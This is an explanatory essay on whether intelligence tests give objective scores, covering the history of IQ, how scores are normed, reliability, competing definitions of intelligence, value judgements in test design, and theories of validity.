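# Can intelligence be measured objectively? How to judge a score that ranks people

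## How an IQ score is made, and what it could mean to call it objective

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that shows how well a person performed on a set of mental tasks relative to other people of about the same age. The tasks vary by test and include defining words, repeating digits backwards, and finding the next figure in a pattern. Schools use the scores to decide who gets extra help, clinicians use them to help diagnose intellectual disability, and researchers use them to study how people differ. The field that designs such tests and develops their statistics is called psychometrics. People have argued for more than a century about whether the scores are objective, partly because "objective" has several meanings and a test can satisfy one but fail another.

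*The History of Educational Measurement* (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025) traces examinations to China, where officials were testing candidates for government posts more than 3,000 years ago. The theory and statistics of modern testing come from work in England, Germany and France between 1860 and 1910. Two projects from the end of that period, with rather different aims, shaped the IQ score.

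### Spearman's project and Binet's

The English psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to answer the charge that experimental psychology was trivial. His colleagues had spent a quarter of a century timing button presses and measuring how far apart two pinpricks must be for a person to feel both, without showing how these results related to mental life outside the laboratory. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) proposed giving schoolchildren simple tests of hearing, sight and touch, obtaining separate rankings of their intelligence, and calculating how closely their order on the tests matched those rankings. He hoped to determine intelligence "in a definite objective manner" and find a way to measure it precisely.

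Spearman got his rankings of intelligence in different ways at different schools. At a village school in Berkshire, he asked a teacher to name the brightest pupil, then the brightest of those left, and so on. He also had the oldest child rank her schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school". He then had the second-oldest do the same, bringing her in as the first child left so that the two could not confer. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he used examination results corrected for age. A boy who was 20th in the examinations and 22nd in age ranked above a boy who was 15th in the examinations and 16th in age, because he had beaten his expected place by two and the other boy by only one.

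Spearman's objective determination of intelligence began with school marks and villagers' opinions, but he said openly that he was making no assumption about which mental activity best deserved to be called intelligence. For him, the objective part was the next step, where anyone using the same rankings and formula would get the same answer. He thought the method might finally give public examinations a rational basis, because examiners could establish how accurately marks in Greek syntax indicate general intelligence, and how much general intelligence matters for commanding troops or governing provinces.

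Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, in Paris, had a more pressing job, which was to work out how to examine children's intelligence. In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up. The commission ruled that no child should go to a special class without an examination of his intelligence, but left others to decide how to do it. Binet and Simon (1916) explain why this worried them in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English edition of articles they had begun publishing in 1905. A physician at the Vaucluse asylum had described a child who arrived with four certificates, which called him an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate, all technical terms at the time. Besides ignorance, they worried that a doctor who ran an institution might, without noticing it, rate children low on arrival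 and high on departure, making his own treatment look more effective.

Their remedy was a series of short tests of rising difficulty, which they had tried out on children in a Paris hospital and in the city's primary schools. In the easiest, the child follows a lighted match with his eyes. In a slightly harder one, he tells a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood. The examination took at most twenty minutes and required no reading or writing. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) told examiners only to compare the child's present level with that of normal children, and to say nothing about what had caused a delay or whether it would last. He even denied that the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, though he thought its ordering of children was good enough for practical use.

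Spearman and Binet also disagreed about how to measure intelligence. Francis Galton, the Victorian polymath who first tried to measure it, thought it depended on the sharpness of the senses (Minton, 1998), and Spearman followed his lead. Binet thought testing the senses was a waste of time, since Helen Keller was deaf and blind and plainly very intelligent. Spearman was looking for a law about the mind, while Binet wanted a way to sort children that did not depend on which doctor they saw. Modern IQ tests take most of their statistics from Spearman and most of their practical purpose from Binet.

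### From 40 right answers to an IQ of 115

If a ten-year-old answers 40 out of 60 questions correctly on a test, the 40 means very little alone, because the test's makers could have written easier questions. So before publishing the test, they give it to a large, representative sample of ten-year-olds and turn raw marks into scores by comparison with that sample, a process called norming. In an early case described by Hoff (1999), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike and his students established norms for arithmetic, reading and handwriting between 1908 and 1916, so that teachers could compare their pupils with the average of a representative group.

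Suppose the ten-year-olds in the sample average 32. The child is 8 marks above that, and whether 8 is a lot depends on how widely the marks spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To get it, take each mark's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. If five children score 20, 28, 32, 36 and 44, their average is 32, the squared distances are 144, 16, 0, 16 and 144, the average of those is 64, and the standard deviation is 8. Let the whole sample have that same standard deviation. The makers have decided that an average performance gets 100 and that each standard deviation is worth 15 points, so the child's score is

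IQ = 100 + 15 × (40 − 32) / 8 = 115.

A percentile expresses the same position as the percentage of the reference group who score lower. If the scores follow the bell curve, in which most people score near the middle and the numbers fall evenly on both sides, an IQ of 115 is at the 84th percentile. A raw mark of 48 would give an IQ of 130, at the 98th percentile, and a mark of 24 would give an IQ of 85, at the 16th.

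The average IQ is about 100 at every age "by definition and by the process of test development", according to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*. The article also gives a standard deviation of about 16 for revisions of the Stanford-Binet, the American descendant of Binet's scale. On a 16-point scale, the child in the example would score 116 for the same performance. Setting a scale by convention is not a flaw in itself. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, points out that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit also rests on human consensus and not on facts about nature.

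The test's makers also produce the bell shape of IQ scores. If a test is so easy that most children get over 50 out of 60, the raw marks bunch at the top with a long tail below. The makers can replace easy questions with harder ones until the marks look more symmetrical. Or they can assign IQs by rank alone, giving 100 to a child at the 50th percentile, 115 at the 84th and 130 at the 98th. The IQs then form a bell curve whatever the raw marks looked like. A bell-shaped chart of IQs is therefore not evidence that intelligence itself has that distribution.

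The choice of reference group is harder to dismiss as a convention. If the same 40 right answers are compared with a sample of eleven-year-olds who average 36, again with a standard deviation of 8, the child's IQ drops to between 107 and 108, around the 69th percentile. An IQ is a position among people, so nobody can interpret it without knowing who was in the norm sample. That makes it closer to Spearman's "two places better than expected" than to a thermometer reading, which anyone can convert from Fahrenheit to Celsius without knowing how warm other rooms are.

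A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of measurements go together. Galton introduced the coefficient in 1888, in his work on heredity, and Spearman then applied it to test results. Suppose five pupils come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in Latin, and the top two swap places in French. Measured from the middle rank, their positions are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 in Latin and −1, −2, 0, 1, 2 in French. Multiplying each pupil's two numbers and adding the results gives 9. The squares of the numbers add up to 10 in each subject, so the correlation is 9 divided by √(10 × 10), which is 0.9. Identical orders would give 1, exactly reversed orders would give −1, and unrelated orders would give a number near 0. Among the preparatory-school boys, Spearman found correlations of 0.83 between classics and French, 0.64 between English and mathematics, and 0.51 between mathematics and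 music.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. The ten-year-old with 40 right answers might get 38 on another day after a bad night or a few unlucky guesses. Variation here is the square of the standard deviation, which for IQs is 15 × 15 = 225. If random error accounts for 22.5 of the 225, the reliability is 0.90. Nobody can observe this error directly, so test makers give the same people two equivalent versions of the test and correlate the results. Spearman split an observed score into a true score and an error, and used such parallel tests to find out how large the error was, according to the psychology website Personality Project. Even a reliability of 0.90 leaves a margin of error around one child's 115.

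### Four meanings of "objective"

In the simplest sense, a score is objective if it does not depend on who does the marking. The four certificates issued for the child Binet and Simon described were not objective in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses it as freedom from personal bias, and quotes the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison on "mechanical objectivity", the effort to replace individual discretion with fixed routines. It also draws on Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, a history of why officials came to rely on quantification. Porter argues that numbers appeal to weak administrators, because officials whom the public distrusts need a procedure that outsiders can check, whereas those whose judgement is respected can simply use it. The Paris commission fits this account well. Its doctors contradicted each other, and Binet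 warned that parents might coach a child to seem slow in order to get free board and lodging.

Multiple-choice tests easily meet this standard, because two clerks or a scanner using the same answer key will produce the same mark. The same would be true of a quiz on football results labelled "intelligence test", so consistent marking doesn't show that a test measures intelligence. Tests that an examiner gives face to face meet the standard less easily. Binet complained that inexperienced examiners talk too much and help the child without realising. Disputes about the objectivity of IQ are very rarely about the marking.

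A stricter requirement is that different tests of the same kind agree, so that a child's standing does not depend on which one the school bought. Spearman found encouraging correlations of 0.86 on average between two examination papers in the same subject and 0.95 between two complete examinations, but his calculations for the village school put the agreement between rankings of common sense at only 0.64. Agreement also weakens as the content of the tests diverges, falling to 0.51 between mathematics and music, and no formula determines how similar two tests must be before disagreement between them counts as a fault in them.

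Spearman also saw that agreement and disagreement between judges are both ambiguous. He remarked that two people measuring a fossil cave-bear are unlikely to measure different animals by mistake, but two psychologists trying to assess the same faculty can end up measuring different ones. Judges can also agree because they share a prejudice. He worried that this had happened with his village rankings, and checked for it. He concluded that the high correlations in the examinations concerned "the reliability of the testing process" and left open what kinds of intelligence the papers tested.

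In a third sense, a score is objective if it tracks a real feature of the person. The encyclopedia calls the general idea faithfulness to facts. It uses the philosopher Hasok Chang's account of early thermometers to show how agreement can differ from truth. Physicists could not check which fluid expands evenly with heat without a thermometer they already trusted. They settled on air because air thermometers agreed with one another best. This gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the one that best tracked the true temperature, if there was a single true temperature to track.

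Intelligence has the same problem in a worse form. Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the Nonexistent*, reads Spearman as inferring that intelligence exists because a real attribute, which children have more or less of, best explains why those who do well at one task tend to do well at others. Spearman was somewhat more guarded. He concluded that there "really exists a something" that one might provisionally call general intelligence, but he put off the question of its nature, noting that physicists measure electricity without knowing what it ultimately is. If intelligence is a real attribute, Zhao observes, it makes sense to ask which brain structures or genes go with it. If not, "intelligence" is a placeholder for something more basic, or for several things, and explanations that cite it as a cause are incomplete.

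The history of temperature suggests a way forward. As Tal describes it, people first ordered things roughly from cold to hot and built crude instruments based on that ordering. They used the instruments to sharpen the concept of temperature, then used the sharper concept to build better instruments. This circularity was harmless because theory and instruments fit together better with each round. But Tal doubts that the same process will settle what well-being questionnaires measure, because ethical considerations also bear on what they *should* measure.

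On the last of the four meanings, a score is objective if no value judgement enters into it. IQ testing looks weakest here, though that depends largely on where one looks for value judgements. The most obvious one is in the choice of cut-off. Any threshold for a special class will send some children there who do not need it and leave out others who do, so choosing one requires deciding which mistake is worse. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about accepting scientific hypotheses in general. Binet and Simon thought that a place in a special class was no honour, and that children who did not belong there should be spared having it on their record. A defender of the tests can fairly reply that the school chooses the cut-off, which is not part of the score.

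But values shape a test before there is any score to apply. Binet built his scale around judgement, and only secondarily around memory, because of what matters in people's lives: a lack of judgement was "of the utmost importance for practical life". Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021), in *Values in Psychometrics*, go further and argue that the wish to remove personal judgement from testing is itself a social value, one that suits a society that assigns positions by measured ability. They don't find this scandalous, since every science needs some such commitments to get started, but they deny that these ones were inevitable. The early history gives their argument some support. Galton coined the word "eugenics", and Clauser and colleagues describe much educational measurement of the early 1900s as inextricably tied to the eugenics movement.

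If an objective test had to be free of anyone's values, no intelligence test could be objective, and probably no measure of health or inflation could be either. Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, defends claims whose terms depend on a standard of what is good, and looks for rules for using them properly. A weaker requirement seems achievable. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, allows values to influence how much evidence is enough but never to replace evidence. Under this rule, test makers may decide that verbal reasoning matters and write more questions on it, but they may not mark a wrong answer right because the child deserves a place. People can investigate whether real tests follow the rule.

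An answer key ensures only that scorers agree, so judging the child's 115 requires answering several more questions. The first are what "intelligence" means and what would make a test of it valid. The next are how scores on different tests correlate and whether one thing explains the correlations, whether a 15-point difference represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, and how precisely a test can place a single child. Others are whether 115 means the same in another group or generation, what the score predicts, and what information is lost when several abilities are combined into one rank. Applying the same checks to chess ratings, credit scores and other rankings of people then helps show which difficulties are specific to IQ.

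## Defining intelligence before measuring it

Binet and Simon had a working scale long before psychologists agreed on what it measured. Serpico (2025), in *Intelligence*, an article for an encyclopedia of theoretical psychology, notes that attempts to measure intelligence came before attempts to define it, and that the early test makers were mostly pragmatists. A definition still matters because it determines which questions belong in a test. Suppose the ten-year-old with an IQ of 115 earned it on vocabulary, number and pattern questions. If the test makers had thought that intelligence included getting on with other people, they would have written different questions, and the same child might have scored 105 or 125.

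### What the tests test

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, defined intelligence as "what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke at psychology's expense. Psychologists knew by then that people differ widely on a test, that most of them cannot change their scores much by trying again, and that a second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. Boring wanted a name for whatever produced these results, without assuming anything more about it. He regretted that psychologists had picked "intelligence", since the everyday word covers so much more. He thought they could widen the definition later by finding out which other abilities correlate with test scores.

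The narrow definition was useful straight away. US Army psychologists had tested recruits during the First World War and reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age, just as people stop growing taller by about twenty. Skill and knowledge presumably go on growing through adult life. He also mentioned army surgeons who did badly on the tests but were plainly good at their jobs, which is puzzling only if we assume the score describes a person's whole mind.

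Boring's definition gives no way to identify which tests are intelligence tests. Even a football quiz labelled "intelligence test" would qualify. Boring could answer that the quiz would rank people differently from the other tests, but this assumes that some tests already count as intelligence tests, and psychologists chose those with the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" in mind. The journalist Walter Lippmann had made a related point in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922). People have learned to isolate length as a quality, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, so anyone can check a foot rule against the standard foot. Boring conceded that nobody had isolated intelligence in this way, and that it appears only through some particular ability such as arithmetic.

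Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, use IQ as their main example of an operational definition, one that identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. They describe another problem with such definitions. If intelligence is defined as whatever the Stanford-Binet measures, then a new test measures intelligence only as far as it reproduces Stanford-Binet scores, and nobody could ever show that the new test was better. Scientists usually gain confidence in a measurement when very different methods agree, and an operational definition makes it hard to say what the methods agree about. Van der Maas and colleagues have since defended Boring's formula with an argument that depends on why the tests correlate.

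Later in the same essay, Boring departs from his own definition by comparing intelligence to power in the physicist's sense, the work done in a given time. He uses the comparison to answer the complaint that timed tests penalise slow, accurate workers. Someone with less power, he says, has to climb the hill in low gear and gets there later. This may be right, but it is a claim about what intelligence is, and it doesn't follow from his definition. If test makers had happened to prefer untimed tests, "what the tests test" would have depended much less on speed.

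### Quick learners, skilled people and musicians

Other definitions concern what intelligence consists of. According to *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an article from the early days of testing, some psychologists defined it as the capacity to adapt quickly and effectively to any situation that suddenly arises, while others openly declined to define it. A test based strictly on the adaptation definition would have to surprise people, perhaps with an unfamiliar tool or a game with strange rules. It would include little vocabulary, because children have had years to learn it.

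The best-known modern definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. A test based on this definition would contain analogies, number series and incomplete patterns. It could also include vocabulary, on the theory that people who learn quickly will have picked up more words. The questions are only evidence of the capability, so the test's makers can replace one kind with another that is better evidence.

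Lloyd Humphreys, another American psychologist, left the underlying capability out of his definition. In 1971 he defined intelligence as "the acquired repertoire of intellectual (or cognitive) skills" that a person has at a particular time, as Linn (1989) reports in *Intelligence*, the introduction to a volume in Humphreys's honour. On this view vocabulary and arithmetic are part of intelligence itself, and the test maker's job is to sample the repertoire fairly, much as an examiner samples a syllabus. The definition requires no assumption about how much of the repertoire people owe to their genes. Linn thinks this avoids a common confusion, in which people take "real" intelligence to be a fixed, inborn capacity, which Humphreys regarded as imaginary, and then reject every test because none measures it.

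These definitions lead to different interpretations of the same data. Boring believed that a child's relative standing hardly changes after age five, and concluded that intelligence is largely predetermined by then. Humphreys presented data showing that intelligence is fairly unstable over several years, especially in young children, and also from parent to child and across whole populations. If a girl scores 100 at six and 112 at ten, someone who thinks of intelligence as a fixed capacity has to suppose that at least one score was wrong. For Humphreys, both could be right, because the girl may have added to her repertoire faster than other children.

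His definition still requires someone to decide which skills count as "intellectual". The same difficulty applies to newer proposals of this type, such as Coelho Mollo's in *Intelligent Behaviour*. The paper finds little agreement on what intelligence is, within or between the sciences that study it, and offers a behavioural, operational account that they could share.

Two psychologists have argued that the usual list of skills is much too short. In 1983, Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences. According to Serpico, IQ tests already draw on the linguistic, logical-mathematical and visual-spatial ones, and Gardner added others, including musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence. Part of his evidence came from patients whose brain damage had impaired one ability, such as language, and spared another, such as mathematics. In 1985, Robert Sternberg kept the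 analytical ability that IQ tests require but gave equal importance to creative and practical intelligence. He also stressed that what people mean by "intelligence" varies with time and place. A test based on Gardner's theory might ask a child to sing back a tune or work out why two friends have quarrelled, while one based on Sternberg's might describe a difficult week at work and ask what to do first.

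Critics usually reply either that the added abilities correlate with the old ones, so a conventional test already captures much of what they would contribute, or that nobody has a good test of them. The second objection has some force against Gardner, since Serpico finds few standardised tests for the abilities Gardner proposed. It has less force against Sternberg, who built tests of practical and creative problem-solving with his colleagues and found that these tests helped predict academic and professional achievement beyond what IQ predicted.

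Two abilities can be correlated and still be distinct, which weakens the complaint about correlation. Mathematics and music were correlated in Spearman's results, but no school would conclude that it could stop examining music and use the mathematics marks instead. The lack of a good test doesn't show that an ability is unimportant or unreal, though it is an excellent reason to leave that ability out of a score for now. Some critics would accept that musical ability exists and matters, but would call it a talent rather than intelligence. Since both sides then agree on the facts, their remaining disagreement is about which abilities deserve a prestigious name.

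### How far the experts agree

Experts seem divided when asked to define intelligence. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium in which fourteen psychologists gave their views. Lewis Terman, who had produced the Stanford-Binet, emphasised abstract thinking, Rudolf Pintner chose adaptation to new situations, and Herbert Woodrow preferred "the capacity to acquire capacity". When Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen theorists, they got about two dozen different answers. Serpico reports that surveys of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have collected dozens of definitions, in which abstract reasoning and the ability to learn recur.

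Asking experts to write their own definitions probably exaggerates their disagreement, because they get no credit for repeating a colleague's. For *The IQ Controversy, the Media and Public Policy* (1988), Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman instead asked roughly 1,000 experts to mark which of thirteen abilities and traits were important elements of intelligence, and 661 replied. Nearly all of them chose abstract reasoning (99%), problem-solving (98%) and the capacity to acquire knowledge (96%). Fewer chose memory (81%), adaptation to one's environment (77%) and creativity (60%). Only 24% chose sharpness of the senses, which Galton had tried to use as a measure of intelligence.

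Nearly everyone accepts certain abilities, such as reasoning, as part of intelligence, but opinion splits on others. This helps defenders of IQ tests, because a test full of reasoning problems covers the least disputed part. However, a clear majority also counted creativity as part of intelligence, and most experts thought the tests did not measure it adequately, which makes the tests harder to defend.

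Signatures are harder to interpret than checklists. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the 1994 statement and 52 did, but some of those who refused did not dispute its content. Linn cites John Carroll and John Horn's judgement that agreement on the fundamentals of measuring ability outweighs disagreement. He adds that psychologists agree in rejecting the idea of a fixed capacity, but that the consensus starts to break down when they try to define intelligence or choose acceptable measures of it. Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence here than it would be in chemistry, because many of them learned what intelligence is from the tests.

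### From a word to a number

Bradburn and colleagues divide measurement into three steps. The first is to characterise the concept by saying what does and does not fall under it. The second is to represent the concept with categories, an order or a numerical scale that suits it. The third is to write procedures for assigning a value to each case. A measure is good only if the steps fit together, and in practice people go back and forth between them.

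Short-term memory for numbers is an easy example. It can be defined as how many digits a person can hold in mind for a few seconds, and represented by a whole number. To measure it, an examiner reads out digits at one per second, making the list longer until the person fails. Anyone who doubts the result can see where to object. Some people may group the digits into dates, for example, in which case the procedure no longer matches the definition.

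The steps can be badly mismatched when a concept is broader. Bradburn and colleagues discuss the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire that doctors use to rate the severity of depression. It allots up to four points to suicidal thoughts and attempts, up to six to insomnia and up to four to fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can therefore get the same total on these questions as a fidgety patient who sleeps badly, and a sedative could improve the score without relieving the depression. The scale's procedures are clear, but the fault lies in an earlier step, how the numbers represent what people mean by severe depression.

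Some concepts can't be defined precisely. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath called them *Ballungen*, from the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. Everyday use has given them many meanings. Their cases may share no central feature, and which features matter depends on the purpose. Bradburn and colleagues give health, poverty and quality of life as examples, in contrast to "pinpoint" concepts such as age, which refer to one definite thing. They say that *Ballungen* tend to carry value judgements or to have grown out of everyday words with several uses.

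They do not classify intelligence as pinpoint or packed, but it fits the description of a packed concept rather well. People apply the word to a child who learns to read early, a mechanic who can diagnose an engine by ear, and a diplomat. But temperature was also once a rough everyday idea and is now a pinpoint concept, and research may find one definite thing at the centre of intelligence too. Until it does, test makers have to treat the everyday word as packed. They commonly keep one definable part and discard the rest, report several numbers side by side, or combine the numbers into an index.

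Each strategy has a drawback. With the first, people go on using the old word. Bradburn and colleagues point out that one medical trial may report better quality of life because patients can walk further, and another because they are in less pain, and nobody can compare the two results. Similarly, two school programmes could both "raise intelligence", one by teaching words and the other by practising puzzles. Serpico thinks that many researchers have adopted something like this first strategy. Their position is close to Boring's starting point, because they accept that test-based theories may concern only "general intelligence", which is mostly the ability people use in solving tests, and that intelligence in the wider sense also includes practical sense and creativity.

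### Boys, girls and the 1937 Stanford-Binet

When a test covers only part of a concept that has several parts, somebody has chosen which part. A decision that Terman made with his colleague Maud Merrill shows how such a choice can affect the results. On the 1916 Stanford-Binet, girls scored slightly higher than boys up to the age of thirteen, by two or three points at most ages. Terman considered the difference negligible. He and Merrill then spent years revising the test, which was widely used. As the revision went to press, Time magazine reported that some 250,000 people, most of them schoolchildren, had taken the old test in the previous year.

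Terman and Merrill described their method in the manual, *Measuring Intelligence* (1937). They tried out many more tasks than they needed and discarded a few that showed the largest differences between the sexes, because they thought these were probably unfair. Many of the remaining tasks still favoured boys or girls, but the advantages roughly cancelled out over the whole scale, so boys and girls got about the same average IQ.

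The mix of questions on a test can determine which group scores higher. Suppose a 20-question test has two kinds of question. Boys get 60% of both kinds right, while girls get 50% of the first kind and 70% of the second.

- With ten of each kind, boys and girls both average 12.
- With fifteen of the first kind and five of the second, boys average 12 and girls 11.
- With five of the first kind and fifteen of the second, boys average 12 and girls 13.

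Nobody's abilities have changed from one version to the next. The equal averages of 1937 therefore do not show that the sexes are equally intelligent, since the makers had selected tasks that would produce them. The girls' small lead in 1916 does not show that girls are more intelligent either. It also depended on the mix of tasks, although no one had chosen the mix to produce it. A test maker who refuses to think about sex differences will still choose some mix of tasks, and that mix will produce some difference or other.

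The children's performance limited the results that the makers could get by choosing tasks. If girls had done much better on every plausible test of reasoning, memory and vocabulary, no selection from those tests could have made the averages equal. The makers needed to drop only a few tasks to balance the scale, which is some evidence that the sex differences ran in both directions and were mostly modest. The children of professionals also scored well above the children of labourers, but Terman and Merrill did not look for tasks that would remove that gap. They assumed that a large sex difference on a question probably meant the question was faulty, while a class difference was probably real, though someone with other convictions could have assumed the reverse.

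### Whether a chosen content can give an objective score

Alexandrova calls the kind of statement that results from such choices a "mixed claim". This is an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential value judgement (a prudential one concerns what is good for a person). Her main example is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can check it against data, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. She does not discuss intelligence, but "schooling raises intelligence" seems to be a mixed claim whenever people choose the test's content partly by asking which abilities are worth having. Wijsen and colleagues observe that this choice comes before the technical work, and that policymakers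 and applied psychologists have more say in it than statisticians do.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could keep value judgements of this kind out of their results. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal specifies. A psychologist who follows Nagel would report an IQ as a conditional statement, such as "If intelligence is skill with words, numbers and patterns, then this child has more of it than 84% of ten-year-olds." Gardner could accept that statement while rejecting its definition of intelligence.

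Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to make a value judgement in choosing which "if" to investigate. Asking the public won't settle the choice, since people disagree even within one community, and researchers can't study every possible definition. Leaving the choice to philosophers ignores how research works, because questions of value come up at every stage and scientists often know things that bear on the answers. After test makers agree to measure verbal ability, they still have to decide whether "regatta" is a fair word to ask about, whether slow readers get more time, and whether an odd but clever answer earns half a mark.

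That is a good argument against the idea that values matter only at the beginning, but it doesn't show that the resulting score is subjective. Unlike with a loose concept such as well-being, the makers of an intelligence test can write down all of these decisions as questions, time limits and marking rules. Two examiners who disagree about what intelligence is will still arrive at the same score for the same child. Alexandrova accepts something like Douglas's rule, that values should play no further part once researchers have chosen their measures and methods, but she thinks more is needed.

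One reason is that the early decisions can rule out certain findings. A questionnaire about satisfaction with life, she points out, can never identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, a teacher could learn something about one girl's reasoning from the 1937 Stanford-Binet, but the test was nearly useless for finding out whether girls in general reason better than boys. To draw conclusions from a score, people have to know which conclusions the test's makers had already settled.

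She also worries that scientists will impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, and that scientists will not notice they are making value judgements at all. She proposes three rules to guard against these dangers, and all three apply quite easily to intelligence tests.

The first is to state the value judgements openly. Terman and Merrill did this fairly well, since they mentioned the discarded tasks in the manual and gave unfairness as the reason. A school report that gives only "IQ 115" does badly because it leaves these judgements out.

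The second rule is to check whether the result changes much when the disputed judgement changes. One could rescore the ten-year-old with less vocabulary, then with more memory tasks, then with some practical problems. If the IQ stays between 112 and 117, the argument over content makes little difference to this child. If it drops to 98 without the vocabulary, the 115 depended heavily on someone's opinion of how important vocabulary is.

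The third rule is to consult the people affected when results depend on the choice. Alexandrova cites a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing and whether the balance was right. The final list combined life satisfaction and happiness with measures such as life expectancy and educational achievement. Test makers could likewise ask parents, teachers and former pupils about the contents of an intelligence test. Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may achieve little, and public approval would not prove that the contents were correct. But approval would give the people ranked by the test a better reason to trust it than the publisher's word.

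The field mostly works without an agreed definition of intelligence. Serpico finds that researchers now care less about definitions than about practical uses of the tests, and that several theories coexist because they serve different aims. He argues that every theory contains judgements about which human capacities matter and which ones people should foster. A test that emphasises abstract reasoning also makes such a judgement, which its makers can defend because reasoning is the ability that experts most agree on. The score would be easier to defend if they called it a reasoning score.

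## What makes a test valid

The football quiz labelled "intelligence test" lacks validity, however consistently clerks mark it. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that the question of validity is whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure". Hathcoat (2013) notes in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that textbooks still repeat this formula. Hardly anyone objects to it as a general definition, but people disagree about what makes the claim "this test measures intelligence" true, and about whether a bad use of the scores counts against the test.

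As an example of how a score might be used, suppose a school wants to put ten-year-olds with IQs of 115 or more into a fast mathematics class.

### Valid for whatever it correlates with

The least demanding standard comes from the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". A school that followed him would test children in September and correlate their scores with their mathematics marks in June. If the correlation were 0.5, the test would be valid for mathematics marks to that degree. If the scores also correlated 0.3 with parents' income, the test would be valid for that too. In 1950 Anne Anastasi, also an American psychologist, called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, the outcome used to check its scores. Zhao calls this a "thin" conception of validity.

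The thin view, that a test is valid as far as it agrees with some criterion, makes validity easy to check, but it is hard to say which criterion "this test measures intelligence" refers to. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955 they trusted the scale more than the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists would look for whatever was holding back his work or distorting the teachers' judgement. That makes sense if the score and the teachers' judgement are both imperfect signs of something else, as a thermometer and a hand in the bathwater are both imperfect signs of the water's temperature, but not if the test is valid only as far as it matches the teachers.

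Replacing the teachers with a better criterion leaves the same problem, because the new criterion must also be justified. Hathcoat borrows an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which someone sorts apples into good and bad by their colour. To find out whether colour works, he must already have another way of telling good apples from bad, and that method needs checking too. This regress can stop when the criterion is close to what people want in the first place. A typing test for typists meets this condition, and June mathematics marks nearly do, but no such outcome exists for intelligence.

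The thin view also counts far too many tests as valid. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children are taller and know more words, so on this view a tape measure would be a valid vocabulary test. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh observe in *Validity and Truth* that if measurement is nothing more than correlation, everything measures everything else to some extent and every test is valid.

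### A place in a network of laws

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wanted a standard for tests that have no adequate criterion. They used the word "construct" for the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or intelligence. They proposed that researchers validate a test by first stating laws that relate the construct to other things, some of them observable. The researchers then derive predictions from these laws and check whether the scores fit them. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of laws a "nomological network", and held that to say scientifically what a thing is, one must state the laws in which it occurs.

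Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the method with an imaginary test X, which someone claims measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. But perhaps test X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further results help decide between the two interpretations. The correlations below are theirs, and the other columns give roughly what one would expect under each interpretation.

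| Compared with test X | Correlation | Expected if X measures anxiety | Expected if X measures ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating palms after news of a failed exam | 0.50 | positive | positive |
| An existing anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 | positive | little or none |
| Loss of mental efficiency under electric shocks | 0.55 | positive | little or none |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 | positive | little or none |
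| Career aims | negligible | little or none | positive |
| Social class | negligible | little or none | positive |

The four positive correlations are convergent evidence, which means that measures the theory links to the same construct agree. The two negligible correlations are discriminant evidence, which means that the scores are not related to things they shouldn't be related to. The result for sweating palms can't help us decide whether the scores reflect anxiety or ambition, because both predict it. The near-zero correlation with career aims is far more informative, even though it looks like a failure to find anything.

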